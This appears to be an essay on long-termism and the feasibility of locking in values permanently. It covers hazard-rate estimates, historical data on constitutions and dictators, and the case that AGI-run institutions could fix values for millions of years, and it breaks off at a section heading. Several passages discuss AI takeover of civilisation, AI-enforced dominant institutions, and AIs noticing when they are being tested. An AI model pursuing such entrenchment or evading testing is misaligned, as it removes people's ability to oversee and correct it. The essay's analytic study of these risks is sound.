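# Can values be locked in irreversibly? The feasibility premise behind long-termism

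## What the premise says and why long-termists need it

Value lock-in is a state after which the values that guide a being or a civilisation are very unlikely to leave a narrow range for a very long time. The idea matters most to long-termists, who hold that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Some of them think events this century could settle which values guide civilisation for millions or billions of years. That forecast depends on the feasibility premise, the technological claim that people could realistically build minds or institutions that keep their values, and go on acting on them, with almost no chance of later change. If the premise is false, nobody can lock values in, however much power they hold.

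A common illustration is a constitution enforced by AI. The philosopher William MacAskill describes one in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose one government has unrivalled military power and has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The government trains an AGI to understand its constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, which by now consist of AIs and robots. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Later AGIs may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring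 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. In principle, the arrangement could last indefinitely.

"Values" here means the aims or principles by which a being ranks outcomes and chooses actions, including any rule it has for revising them. So a constitution that tells its guardian to obey the result of every election can stay fixed while the laws change every few years. Value drift is a change in values that the being, judging by its original values, would not have endorsed. It would be drift if the guardian slowly came to read "free elections" as "elections with an acceptable result", but not if the constitution were amended by its own procedure. The scheme also needs alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, because an AGI that only appeared to care about the constitution would preserve something else.

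### Three definitions of lock-in

Some definitions of lock-in depend on whether anyone can still make changes. The entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes values that "can no longer be altered". The philosopher Toby Ord's definition is slightly less strict, requiring that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation or a permanent dystopia.

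Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reject this approach because it requires saying who has which options. It is unclear, for example, whether the constitutional AGI has the option of changing the constitution, since it has the physical means but its goals would never lead it to use them. *AGI and Lock-in* instead defines lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. For global value lock-in, the feature is the set of values that powerful actors hold. The uncertainty is that of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and still treats things like the weather as random.

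MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He means effects that could easily have gone differently, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change its expected value.

The definitions differ on rulers who could change their minds but will not. Imagine a council of rulers who never age, who control everything, and who like the society they have made. They could easily vote to remake it at any time, so Ord's wording suggests that nothing is locked in. Finnveden and his co-authors count the case as lock-in if a well-informed observer could predict that the vote will never come, and MacAskill regards such cases as some of the central ones. The choice of definition affects how much the premise demands. The opening definition above is based on probability, so it requires only rulers who are unlikely to change their minds. This makes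 it easier to satisfy than a definition based on ability, which requires a mechanism that binds even the rulers.

MacAskill's term also covers looser cases. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world, and that the winner's system of government then keeps changing for a very long time. No particular law or creed is settled, but which country won may still raise or lower the expected value of everything that follows. MacAskill thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* can be stretched to include this case, and sees no sharp distinction between the two ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges a different weakness, which is that its definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in a first guess from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. That difference matters a good deal for whether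 lock-in would be welcome, but much less for whether it is possible.

### A mind, an institution, a civilisation

One mind might keep its values for ever, an institution might do so, or a single set of values might bind a whole civilisation. None of these guarantees the others. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Even if each copy is stable, the regime lasts only if copies with decades of different experience keep agreeing. Conversely, an institution could keep its values while its members' values changed, provided it regularly replaced those members with new copies of a stored original. An experiment in which an AI model's values shifted over a long conversation would therefore be evidence against the stability of that mind, but little evidence about an institution that restarted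 the model every morning.

To be locked in, a civilisation's values must also survive challenges from outsiders. A dominant institution, meaning an organisation with uncontested military and economic power and the ability to produce any number of loyal AI agents, has no rivals that could threaten it. But a civilisation could also settle into a lasting order without one power ruling it all. MacAskill notes that if defence became so much easier than attack that every power could hold its territory indefinitely, the first division of territory might last. Whether competition between societies would allow that is a separate question.

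Feasibility also differs from likelihood. Finnveden and colleagues call such technology "feasible" if well-resourced people who wanted it could reasonably be expected to develop it, perhaps some time after the first AGI. This is a stronger claim than physical possibility, but it could be true even if nobody ever developed the technology. They allow that almost no one might choose to build an institution whose goal its founders could not later change. MacAskill goes further and forecasts that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. One can accept the premise and still doubt a particular forecast. *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, for instance, grants that values could lock in but argues that long-termist values are unlikely to be the ones locked in, because people are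 partial to themselves and those close to them.

Whether lock-in is desirable is a third question. The same mechanisms might lock in a tyranny, which would be a catastrophe, or a ban on slavery, which many people would be glad to see last a million years.

### How lasting is "irreversible"?

No physical arrangement is literally certain to last, so "irreversible" needs a number. The natural one is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per year that a lasting state ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate is small and constant, then

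chance of lasting *T* years = e^(−*hT*).

An even chance of survival requires *hT* to equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. An even chance of lasting a million years therefore requires an annual hazard rate of about 7 in 10 million. A 90 per cent chance requires a rate of about 1 in 10 million, and an even chance of lasting a billion years requires about 7 in 10 billion. By comparison, a regime with a 1 per cent annual chance of falling has an even chance of lasting about 70 years, and one with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance has an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

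Values with an even chance of surviving for a million years would have to be about as durable as a species of mammal. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite estimates that the average mammalian species lasts between half a million and six million years, which corresponds to an annual hazard rate of between 1.7 and 20 in 10 million. Mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years, so values that lasted for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable would have to survive roughly 10 to 33 of them, as well as everything that people might do.

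The hazard rate need not be constant, which helps the case for lock-in. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secure for ten years uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Seventeen such stages add up to more than a million years. If each stage carried a 4 per cent risk of failure, the chance of getting through all seventeen would be almost exactly half. The threshold of 7 in 10 million is thus an average over the whole period, and a young regime can start far above it. If the risk stays at 4 per cent per stage, however, the chance of survival still falls towards zero, though very slowly. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a regime would need the risk per stage to keep shrinking.

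### The wash-out objection

The hazard rate also gives a simple way to state the main objection to long-termism. Suppose an action today makes every later year better by a fixed amount for as long as its effect survives. If the hazard rate *h* is constant and the future is long enough for the effect to run its course, the expected total benefit is that yearly amount divided by *h*. The action is therefore worth a hundred years of benefit at a hazard rate of 1 per cent, and about 1.4 million years at 7 in 10 million.

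According to the wash-out objection, the effects of nearly everything we do fade, so nobody can predictably improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. It concerns differences in expected value, judged with the information available when people act. Small acts may well alter everything that happens afterwards, but if nobody can tell in which direction, those effects give no reason for choosing one act over another. Greaves and MacAskill think the hypothesis is true of some decisions but not all.

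Their counterexample is what they call a persistent state. History can be pictured as a path through a space whose points are all the conditions the world could be in at one moment. A persistent state is a region of that space where the path, once inside, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. If there are two such regions of unequal value, the world has not yet entered either, and people can now change the odds of entering the better one, then the effect of their action will not wash out quickly.

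Extinction is the standard example because, as Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, an extinction-level disaster could happen in our own time and would rule out any later recovery, and people acting together could prevent it. Extinction would last without anyone maintaining it, unlike a constitution, which someone or something has to keep in force.

Even human extinction may not leave our part of the cosmos empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years left to the Earth. Failing that, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would mostly change *who* lives here. If the replacements were as good as we are, the long-run value of preventing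 extinction would fall by something like three quarters. The percentages are guesses, but even without them, how much extinction matters in the long run depends partly on whether different civilisations would stay different.

### Which conclusions depend on the premise

Much of long-termism doesn't need the premise. Greaves and MacAskill compare long-term projects with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that finding the remaining large asteroids would save 300,000 future lives per $100 if we expect 10^24 future beings, and 0.3 if we expect 10^18. Both estimates are higher than the figure for nets, and neither depends on anyone's values lasting.

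Their most cautious estimate, 10^14 future beings, leaves out space settlement and digital minds. On that estimate, asteroid detection yields 0.00003 lives per $100 and pandemic preparedness 0.02, so neither beats the nets any longer. Of the future-focused spending they assess, only work on the risks of superintelligent AI still does, at the equivalent of 100 lives per $100. Their case for that work includes scenarios in which an AI, or a dictator who hands power to one, controls civilisation for as long as it exists. So on the cautious estimate, the argument relies on something close to the feasibility premise.

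MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, separates two views on which the present is uniquely important. On the "Time of Perils" view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will later fall, because wisdom catches up with technology or because humanity spreads to other planets. On the "Value Lock-In" view, a coming technology will let the people then alive maintain their values indefinitely. Only the second view includes the premise explicitly, but the first may also depend on it. Survival is so valuable on that view because of the long future it makes possible, and we can't expect that future if the risk never falls. Spreading to other planets could lower the risk with little dependence on what people value, but if safety comes from wise institutions, they must stay wise, or at least careful, for a very long time.

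The case for improving the futures in which we survive depends more directly on the premise, or at least on some other source of lasting differences. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian control and so reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If that loss is permanent, it outweighs the reduction in extinction risk, but if regimes always decay within a few centuries, the loss is trivial next to the value of the whole future and the world government is worth having. Two people with the same moral views could therefore disagree about the choice solely because they disagree about whether lock-in is feasible.

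In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, removed lock-in from his own argument. He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. AI would automate science, progress would become explosive, and the world would pass to digital people (minds that run on computers) or to misaligned AI. He kept all of that but assumed that nothing afterwards would be permanent, so that billions of unpredictable years would follow. He concluded that the century would still be the most important for humanity in one sense, as the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. But without lock-in, the argument no longer supports the claim that our choices could affect life in predictable ways for billions of years.

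He thinks most of the spirit of the argument survives. That seems right if the aim is to show that people neglect a huge and possibly imminent change. It is less clear for someone who cares about this century chiefly because of the far future, since for them a last chance to shape the future matters only to the extent that its effects last. Karnofsky adds that this century might decide whether the long-run future is locked in, driven by competition or truly open, and that this would be momentous even if the future turned out to be open. But he suggests that an open future might need deliberate measures to protect it, and those measures would also have to last.

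MacAskill argues that the objection also applies to the sceptics' own priorities. Many long-termists who doubt that we can improve the far future still give high priority to preventing an AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so calling a takeover bad in the long term means judging that this civilisation would be worse than ours and would stay worse. He asks why anyone should be confident about that but have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. One answer is that human futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI's. MacAskill replies that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

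This argument from consistency doesn't prove the premise. A sceptic can still reject the premise by accepting narrower priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who thinks nothing short of extinction has lasting effects should aim only at the survival of civilisation descended from humans, whoever or whatever runs it. Since an AI civilisation would count as a survivor, work on AI alignment would no longer be a long-term priority. Few long-termists would be happy with that, but it is a coherent position.

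### What would have to hold

For the constitution in the opening example to remain in force for a million years, several things must go right together:

1. The record of the values must stay intact, with no accumulation of errors and no loss of every copy.
2. The values must stay meaningful. A clause that protects "persons" is of little use if the guardian cannot tell which of the beings around it are persons.
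3. They must keep motivating the guardian. A perfect copy of a constitution in an archive enforces nothing, and a mind can understand a principle without caring about it.
4. Each successor, whether a new model, a copy or a child, must take on the same values.
5. The whole arrangement must survive rivals, rebels and natural disasters.

Hazard rates from separate causes add up. If these five kinds of failure were equally likely, each would need an average rate below about 1.4 in 10 million a year for the constitution to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Near-perfect storage cannot make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the guardian stops caring.

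## The historical record: why no one has fixed values so far

Many founders have meant their arrangements to last forever. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. Karnofsky supposes that plenty of emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged, and that some elected governments would have liked to fix at least a few things permanently. None of them succeeded, which suggests that others will fail too. How far to trust that prediction depends on how quickly past arrangements broke down and whether the causes will persist.

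### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the best-documented attempts to bind later generations. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced them in every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended once a country formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. Of the 792 they found, 600 had ended. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, though some writers, including Mazzone and Tecimer in *Interconstitutionalism*, quote that figure as an average. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives an average of 16 years from an earlier count, and about 10 for African constitutions.

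If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean an annual risk of 3.6 per cent. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million, which is roughly 50,000 times lower. If the 19 years is really a mean, the annual risk is 5.3 per cent, and the required risk is about 76,000 times lower.

Elkins and colleagues found that the risk falls as constitutions age, perhaps because people come to know and respect an old document. If the yearly risk fell with the square root of age, a 100-year-old constitution would run half the risk of a 25-year-old one. Even then, with a median lifespan of 19 years, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 1 in 10^69. The "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill describes requires a much steeper decline, with the yearly risk roughly halving each time a constitution's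 age doubles.

But constitutions are an imperfect stand-in for values. A new constitution usually keeps much of the old one. Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between replacement constitutions and their predecessors across 92 features. Values can also change while the document survives. Chile kept Pinochet's 1980 constitution, heavily amended, when it moved from dictatorship to democracy.

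Political regimes last somewhat longer. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) places regimes on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) and simulates 100,000 of each. Half of the full autocracies become democracies within about 69 years, a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. Democracies last longer, but fewer than 1 per cent of them survive for 1,450 years. If the rate were constant, about 0.3 per cent of democracies would be lost each year, which is more than 4,000 times too high for lock-in.

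### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters have tried to protect a few principles more strongly than the rest. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, in force since 1949, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, their part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Many lawyers think Article 79(3) would limit even such a replacement, but it can't bind people who no longer accept the Basic Law.

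Constitutional clauses that forbid amendment have become popular. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), found them in about a sixth of constitutions enacted before 1945 and in more than half of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. How well they survive is much less clear. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendment until 1838, but the country adopted a new constitution in 1831. In 1884 French legislators barred any proposal to revise the republican form of government. In 1940 the French parliament handed full powers to Marshal Pétain, ending the Republic. Drafters restored the clause in 1946 and included it again in 1958. The principle survived the gap because many French people still wanted a republic.

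Elkins and colleagues give a reason to expect rigid clauses to fail. In their account, constitutions usually end because a leader wants more power than they allow. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted re-election in the 1990s and early 2000s, but they got their constitutions amended, and those constitutions stayed in force. The statistical results fit this pattern. Constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer, which is awkward for anyone hoping to fix values, because the content of those constitutions can change.

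### Four causes of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* groups the causes of past instability into four categories: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology or forms of society, and internal rebellion. The paper does not present the list as complete, and the causes overlap.

Even without conquest, a foreign threat can overturn a policy that was stable at home. While Japan was largely closed to outsiders, its rulers suppressed guns almost completely. After a US fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared a fight with well-equipped foreigners. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime by being visibly better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in the West were so obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to fear or envy. But Karnofsky thinks that, of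 the causes of change, competition between societies is the one new technology is least likely to remove.

The Soviet Union also shows what happens when leaders age and die. It had eight leaders in 69 years, with no fixed term of office and no settled way of choosing the next one (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022, *After Putin*). Stalin died in 1953 after 26 years in power. Khrushchev liberalised, Brezhnev reversed much of the liberalisation, and Gorbachev liberalised again. At that rate of turnover, a regime would need about 116,000 handovers to last a million years. For an even chance of keeping its values through all of them, the risk of losing those values at each handover could be no higher than about 6 in a million. AI systems that did not age would need far fewer handovers.

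New technology can favour some values over others, or change which ideas spread. When Luther challenged the Catholic Church, printers could copy his arguments faster than anyone could confiscate them. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin compared European cities with and without an early press. He used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to separate the effect of printing from other differences between cities. He found that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. New technology would stop changing values if society ever ran out of important things to invent.

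Internal rebellions that succeed usually do so because the ruler's own supporters let them. Blaise Compaoré had governed Burkina Faso since 1987 when several loyalists left him in 2010, one of whom founded what became the largest opposition party. Soldiers and police protested in 2011, and some of the army mutinied. Compaoré resigned when crowds protested in 2014. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that protests of this kind depend on elites, typically in the security forces, either refusing to protect the ruler or stepping in to remove him. *AGI and Lock-in* treats rebellions that win despite loyal security forces as a separate problem. Loyal robots would prevent a rebellion like Burkina Faso's, but rebels strong enough to defeat the robots could still win.

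### Would ageless dictators rule for ever?

Caplan wrote in Econlib (2005) that the deep question is whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, and he favours accident. By his account, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, some lost wars and the others ended when a new leader relaxed the system. He thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China.

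In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan also argues that successors are milder because revolutions bring ruthless true believers to the top, while settled regimes attract cautious careerists. Gorbachev was one of the careerists, and when his reforms got out of hand, he would not return to mass murder to save his position. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2010) that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have killed a few million people and would still be in power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave an 80 per cent chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

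Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford University, disagreed on the same podcast. He had used a database of political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age change the yearly chance of losing power. The model predicted that if authoritarian leaders did not age, their average time in power, about 12 years, would rise by only four years. New dictators have many enemies and are often overthrown quickly. Those who survive get rid of their rivals and become safer, but their risk of losing power gradually rises again later, only partly because of age. Sandberg thinks the main danger to a dictator is the ambitious people around him.

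Sandberg does not seem to have published the analysis. *AGI and Lock-in* described the results as forthcoming in 2023, and in 2024 a commenter on the forum post *Forever Leaders* was still citing an online discussion of them. Without the full model, nobody else can check how much the four-year figure depends on the model's assumptions.

An average over all dictators may also be the wrong figure for this question, because most do not grow old in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied the 181 leaders who ruled authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way to lose power, at 31 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for revolts and 10 per cent for coups. For leaders aged 65 or over who had also concentrated power in their own hands, the figure for death in office was 50 per cent. Ageing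 may also weaken a leader's hold on power before death. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, linked chronic illness to when and how leaders lose office, especially in autocracies.

The older strongmen in that last group ruled for 36 years on average, 16 of them after their twentieth year in power. By a rough calculation, this implies that from then on their yearly risk of losing power was about 6 per cent, half of it from natural death. If they stopped ageing and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent and they could expect another 32 years instead of 16. That gain of 16 years is much larger than Sandberg's four, but a 3 per cent yearly risk is still some 45,000 times too high for a regime to last a million years.

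The averages could hide a few exceptional dictators who would matter more for lock-in than all the rest. If one dictator in fifty had so firm a grip that only death could end his rule, the data would contain about four such people, and they would look the same as any other ruler who died of natural causes.

Caplan's claim is about what happens to a regime's ideology, and Sandberg's is about how long one person stays in charge. The evidence on the first question is mixed. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 (*What happens when ailing dictators die*, Good Authority, 2016). The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. After other kinds of exit, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. A ruler's natural death in office therefore seldom brings down the regime. The comparison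 is somewhat unfair, though, because a leader whose regime is already collapsing is less likely to be in office when he dies.

A regime can survive and still change its policies. *After Putin* reports that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially when he had ruled for 20 years or more. This is the pattern Caplan describes, but part of the easing may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign.

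China is a harder case for Caplan, who calls the country amazingly lucky to have got the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping after Mao instead of another fanatic. The historian Joseph Torigian, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), says that the party already largely agreed on the need for drastic change after the Cultural Revolution. Hua Guofeng, the successor Mao had named, also wanted it. In *Prestige Manipulation and Coercion*, Torigian presents the struggles after Stalin and Mao more as a settling of scores than as a contest between visions of the future. If Torigian is right, Mao's death mattered a great deal, and more than the choice of his successor. An unageing Mao might have held the consensus back for decades, but a carefully chosen heir would not have been enough to do so.

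### Values that did last

Some religions have lasted longer than any constitution. Jews, Christians and Buddhists still revere texts composed about two thousand years ago or earlier, and copyists preserved some of them well. The Great Isaiah Scroll from the Dead Sea caves is about a thousand years older than the medieval manuscripts that modern Hebrew Bibles are based on, yet its text is largely the same, with many small variants.

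The moral teaching that people draw from these texts has been less stable than their wording. Christian churches accepted slavery for most of their history and now condemn it. Medieval theologians held that charging interest on a loan was a sin, but most Christians today accept the practice.

Even if a religion's values had not changed at all in two thousand years, that would be weak evidence that they could last much longer. Values with about a 3.5 in 10,000 chance of changing each year have an even chance of lasting two thousand years, and that rate is 500 times the one that would give them an even chance of lasting a million. The religion would also be a survivor, since thousands of other cults have disappeared.

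Force has sometimes removed a set of values for good. The Cathars were a Christian sect in what is now southern France who held that an evil power had made the material world. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209, and inquisitors then spent decades questioning whole villages and pursuing believers. They burned the last known Cathar holy man of the region in 1321, and the sect never recovered. So even with medieval technology, rulers can narrow the range of values open to later generations. But the persecution did not secure the persecutors' own values, since the same region became a stronghold of French Protestantism in the sixteenth century.

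Economists have found subtler evidence that values persist without anyone enforcing them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had Jewish communities in the fourteenth century. During the Black Death, people in some of these towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the plague and murdered them. Nearly six hundred years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were rare in all the towns, but roughly six times as likely in those where the medieval murders had taken place. Those towns also gave more votes to the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the idea that contact with outsiders gradually weakens values.

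The main objection to such studies is that places near each other tend to be alike in many ways, so a map of almost anything in the past may match a map of something today by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise in which neighbouring places had similar values. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the original variable did.

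Studies of migrants are less exposed to this problem. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country. Those whose ancestors had farmed with the plough, which favoured male strength, held less equal views about men and women. Some attitudes probably do last for centuries. But these studies measure differences between group averages, and those differences can persist even while the values of both groups change greatly. Average German attitudes towards Jews, for example, changed between 1348 and 1928, and have changed again since.

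### From past flux to future flux

People have transmitted texts, institutions and some attitudes for centuries, but nobody has kept a whole set of values fixed for even a few thousand years. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but denies that we can infer from this that the flux will continue. In his Forethought essay, he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always ends up in a single slot.

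The comparison with a roulette wheel rests on a simple model. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a state that nobody ever leaves. The chance of avoiding that state would be about 60 per cent over five thousand years of recorded history, but under 1 per cent over 50,000 years. A long record of change is therefore compatible with eventual stability. *AGI and Lock-in* and Karnofsky both make a version of this argument, but it assumes that such a state exists, which is what a sceptic doubts. We know that a roulette wheel has slots and that friction will slow the ball, but somebody has to show that a civilisation has anything similar.

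The case for lock-in rests mainly on the claim that the causes of past change can be removed. People in the past died, could not choose their children's values and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. If technology removes those limits, past failures are weak evidence about new attempts. Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, because they live longer and have become better at keeping power. Karnofsky adds that most governments today aren't trying to freeze society, since voters expect them to improve it. History therefore contains fewer serious attempts at lock-in than the number of fallen regimes suggests.

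Removing the known causes may not be enough, though. Even if the four causes in *AGI and Lock-in* accounted for 99.9 per cent of the cases in which a constitution ended, and technology eliminated all four, the remaining 0.1 per cent would leave a hazard rate of about 3.6 in 100,000 a year, some 50 times the million-year threshold. A cause that rare would have ended perhaps one of the 600 defunct constitutions, and historians would have no reason to notice it. So they can use the record to identify the common ways for values to fail, but not to show that the list is complete to the precision that the premise requires.

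The record is even less informative about beings that do not die. Every old ruler in the data had an ageing brain and knew that death was coming, so nobody can separate the effects of age from those of long experience. Sandberg's model removes ageing, but it is based on how ageing leaders with ageing rivals held on to power. An heir who expects to live for centuries might wait more patiently for the throne, or might realise that it will never fall vacant and try to seize it early. The Catholic Church has lasted longer than any ruler could, but only by replacing all its members every few decades. No one has observed a single mind holding power for three hundred years, so there is no direct evidence of whether its values would stay the same.

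## The argument that advanced AI would make lock-in feasible

Even if technology could remove the old causes of change, something would still have to hold values in place. The most detailed proposal is *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted on the EA Forum in October 2022. They argue that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years.

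### Where the argument came from

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. Bostrom thought a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging.

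That claim is about power, and lasting power doesn't guarantee lasting values. A world republic could hold off every challenger for a million years while its voters changed their minds about everything else. For values to last, the agency in power must also keep the same goals.

The physicist Jess Riedel addressed that further step in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). According to an AI-generated abstract of the notes, their main claim is that if stable, goal-directed AGI exists, it could permanently fix its goals, and those goals could then largely determine the future of the accessible universe. If the abstract is accurate, the claim assumes that the AGI is stable, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. *AGI and Lock-in*, parts of which began as an unfinished report by Riedel, argues for stability as well. Finnveden was its lead author, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas.

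The paper contrasts its conclusion with four other pictures of the long-term future. Humanity might soon die out. Competition might turn all intelligent life into efficient reproducers. Moral reflection might lead everyone to the same goal. Or the future might stay unpredictable, with nobody ever able to foresee the next thousand years. Finnveden and his co-authors think the last of these is unlikely but accept that someone could reasonably argue for any of the other three. They claim that many different futures could be made stable, and that which one we get depends on what happens early on.

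### The four premises

The argument assumes that AGI exists. It can be set out as follows:

1. People could store detailed specifications of many different values, in the form of whole minds, without losing any information.
2. With enough time and money, they could build AI systems that are aligned with those values.
3. An institution made up of such systems could suppress value drift, even if individual systems sometimes changed their goals.
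4. If the institution had uncontested military and economic power, it could withstand disasters, rebels and rivals.

It follows that a dominant institution could pursue the values its founders chose for at least millions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in might take less effort than this. Values might settle by default in a world where technology had stopped advancing, people no longer aged, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and AIs were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. The argument's four premises describe only one way to achieve lock-in, so a flaw in one of them would not show that lock-in is impossible.

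### Storing values as minds

Written documents do not preserve the judgement needed to apply them to new situations. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought of a technology they had never imagined. A stored mind could answer that question. The most direct way to store one would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does. Alternatively, the founders could discuss edge cases with an AGI at length and leave it a large amount of data about themselves, from which it could predict their answers.

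This would allow founders to preserve complicated aims, such as making all major decisions democratically or always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. Some values, such as those that explicitly oppose being locked in, would be unsuitable. Random damage to the stored copies seems a small problem, because digital error correction can make undetected errors extremely rare.

### The easier alignment problem

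The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires an AI that is aligned with its goal, meaning that it pursues the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and that its failures are accidents. Such an AI may make bad decisions, but it will never act in order to bring the institution down. This matters because backups and spare copies protect against accidents much better than against sabotage.

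Emulations of the founders' brains would share the founders' goals in great detail. But two copies of the same person might come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. People's values also change over time. The authors therefore concentrate on newly designed AIs, which they think could be more reliable than human officials. An AI need not have competing desires for status or sex, its makers could test it in thousands of simulated crises, and they might be able to read its intentions directly from its computations.

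Nobody knows how to align advanced AI reliably, and there are many arguments that the problem could be very hard. The paper argues, for three reasons, that lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of alignment.

The AIs need only be about as capable as humans. Much of the worry about alignment concerns systems far more intelligent than the people checking them. Testers can understand the plans of a system no more capable than they are, and can notice any clues it could use to work out that it is being tested.

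The aligned AIs also would not need to compete with unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could ban those. Without rivals, the institution could use methods that are too slow or wasteful for a company in a race, such as studying one model for twenty years before using it.

Finally, the AIs' values need only be similar enough to the founders'. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can judge some borderline cases differently from the founders, provided that it stops every flagrant violation and seldom interferes with ordinary life. Founders might also prefer one imperfect transfer of their values to an AI over repeated imperfect transfers between human generations. If each generation passed on 99 per cent of the founders' values it had inherited, an AI that captured only 90 per cent but kept them would preserve more of those values from the eleventh generation on.

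The similarity required depends on the goal. A prohibition leaves most of life unaffected, so a slightly wrong version does limited harm. But if the AI's goal is to shape the whole of civilisation, a small mistake affects everything, so the third concession helps much less.

### Four ways to suppress drift

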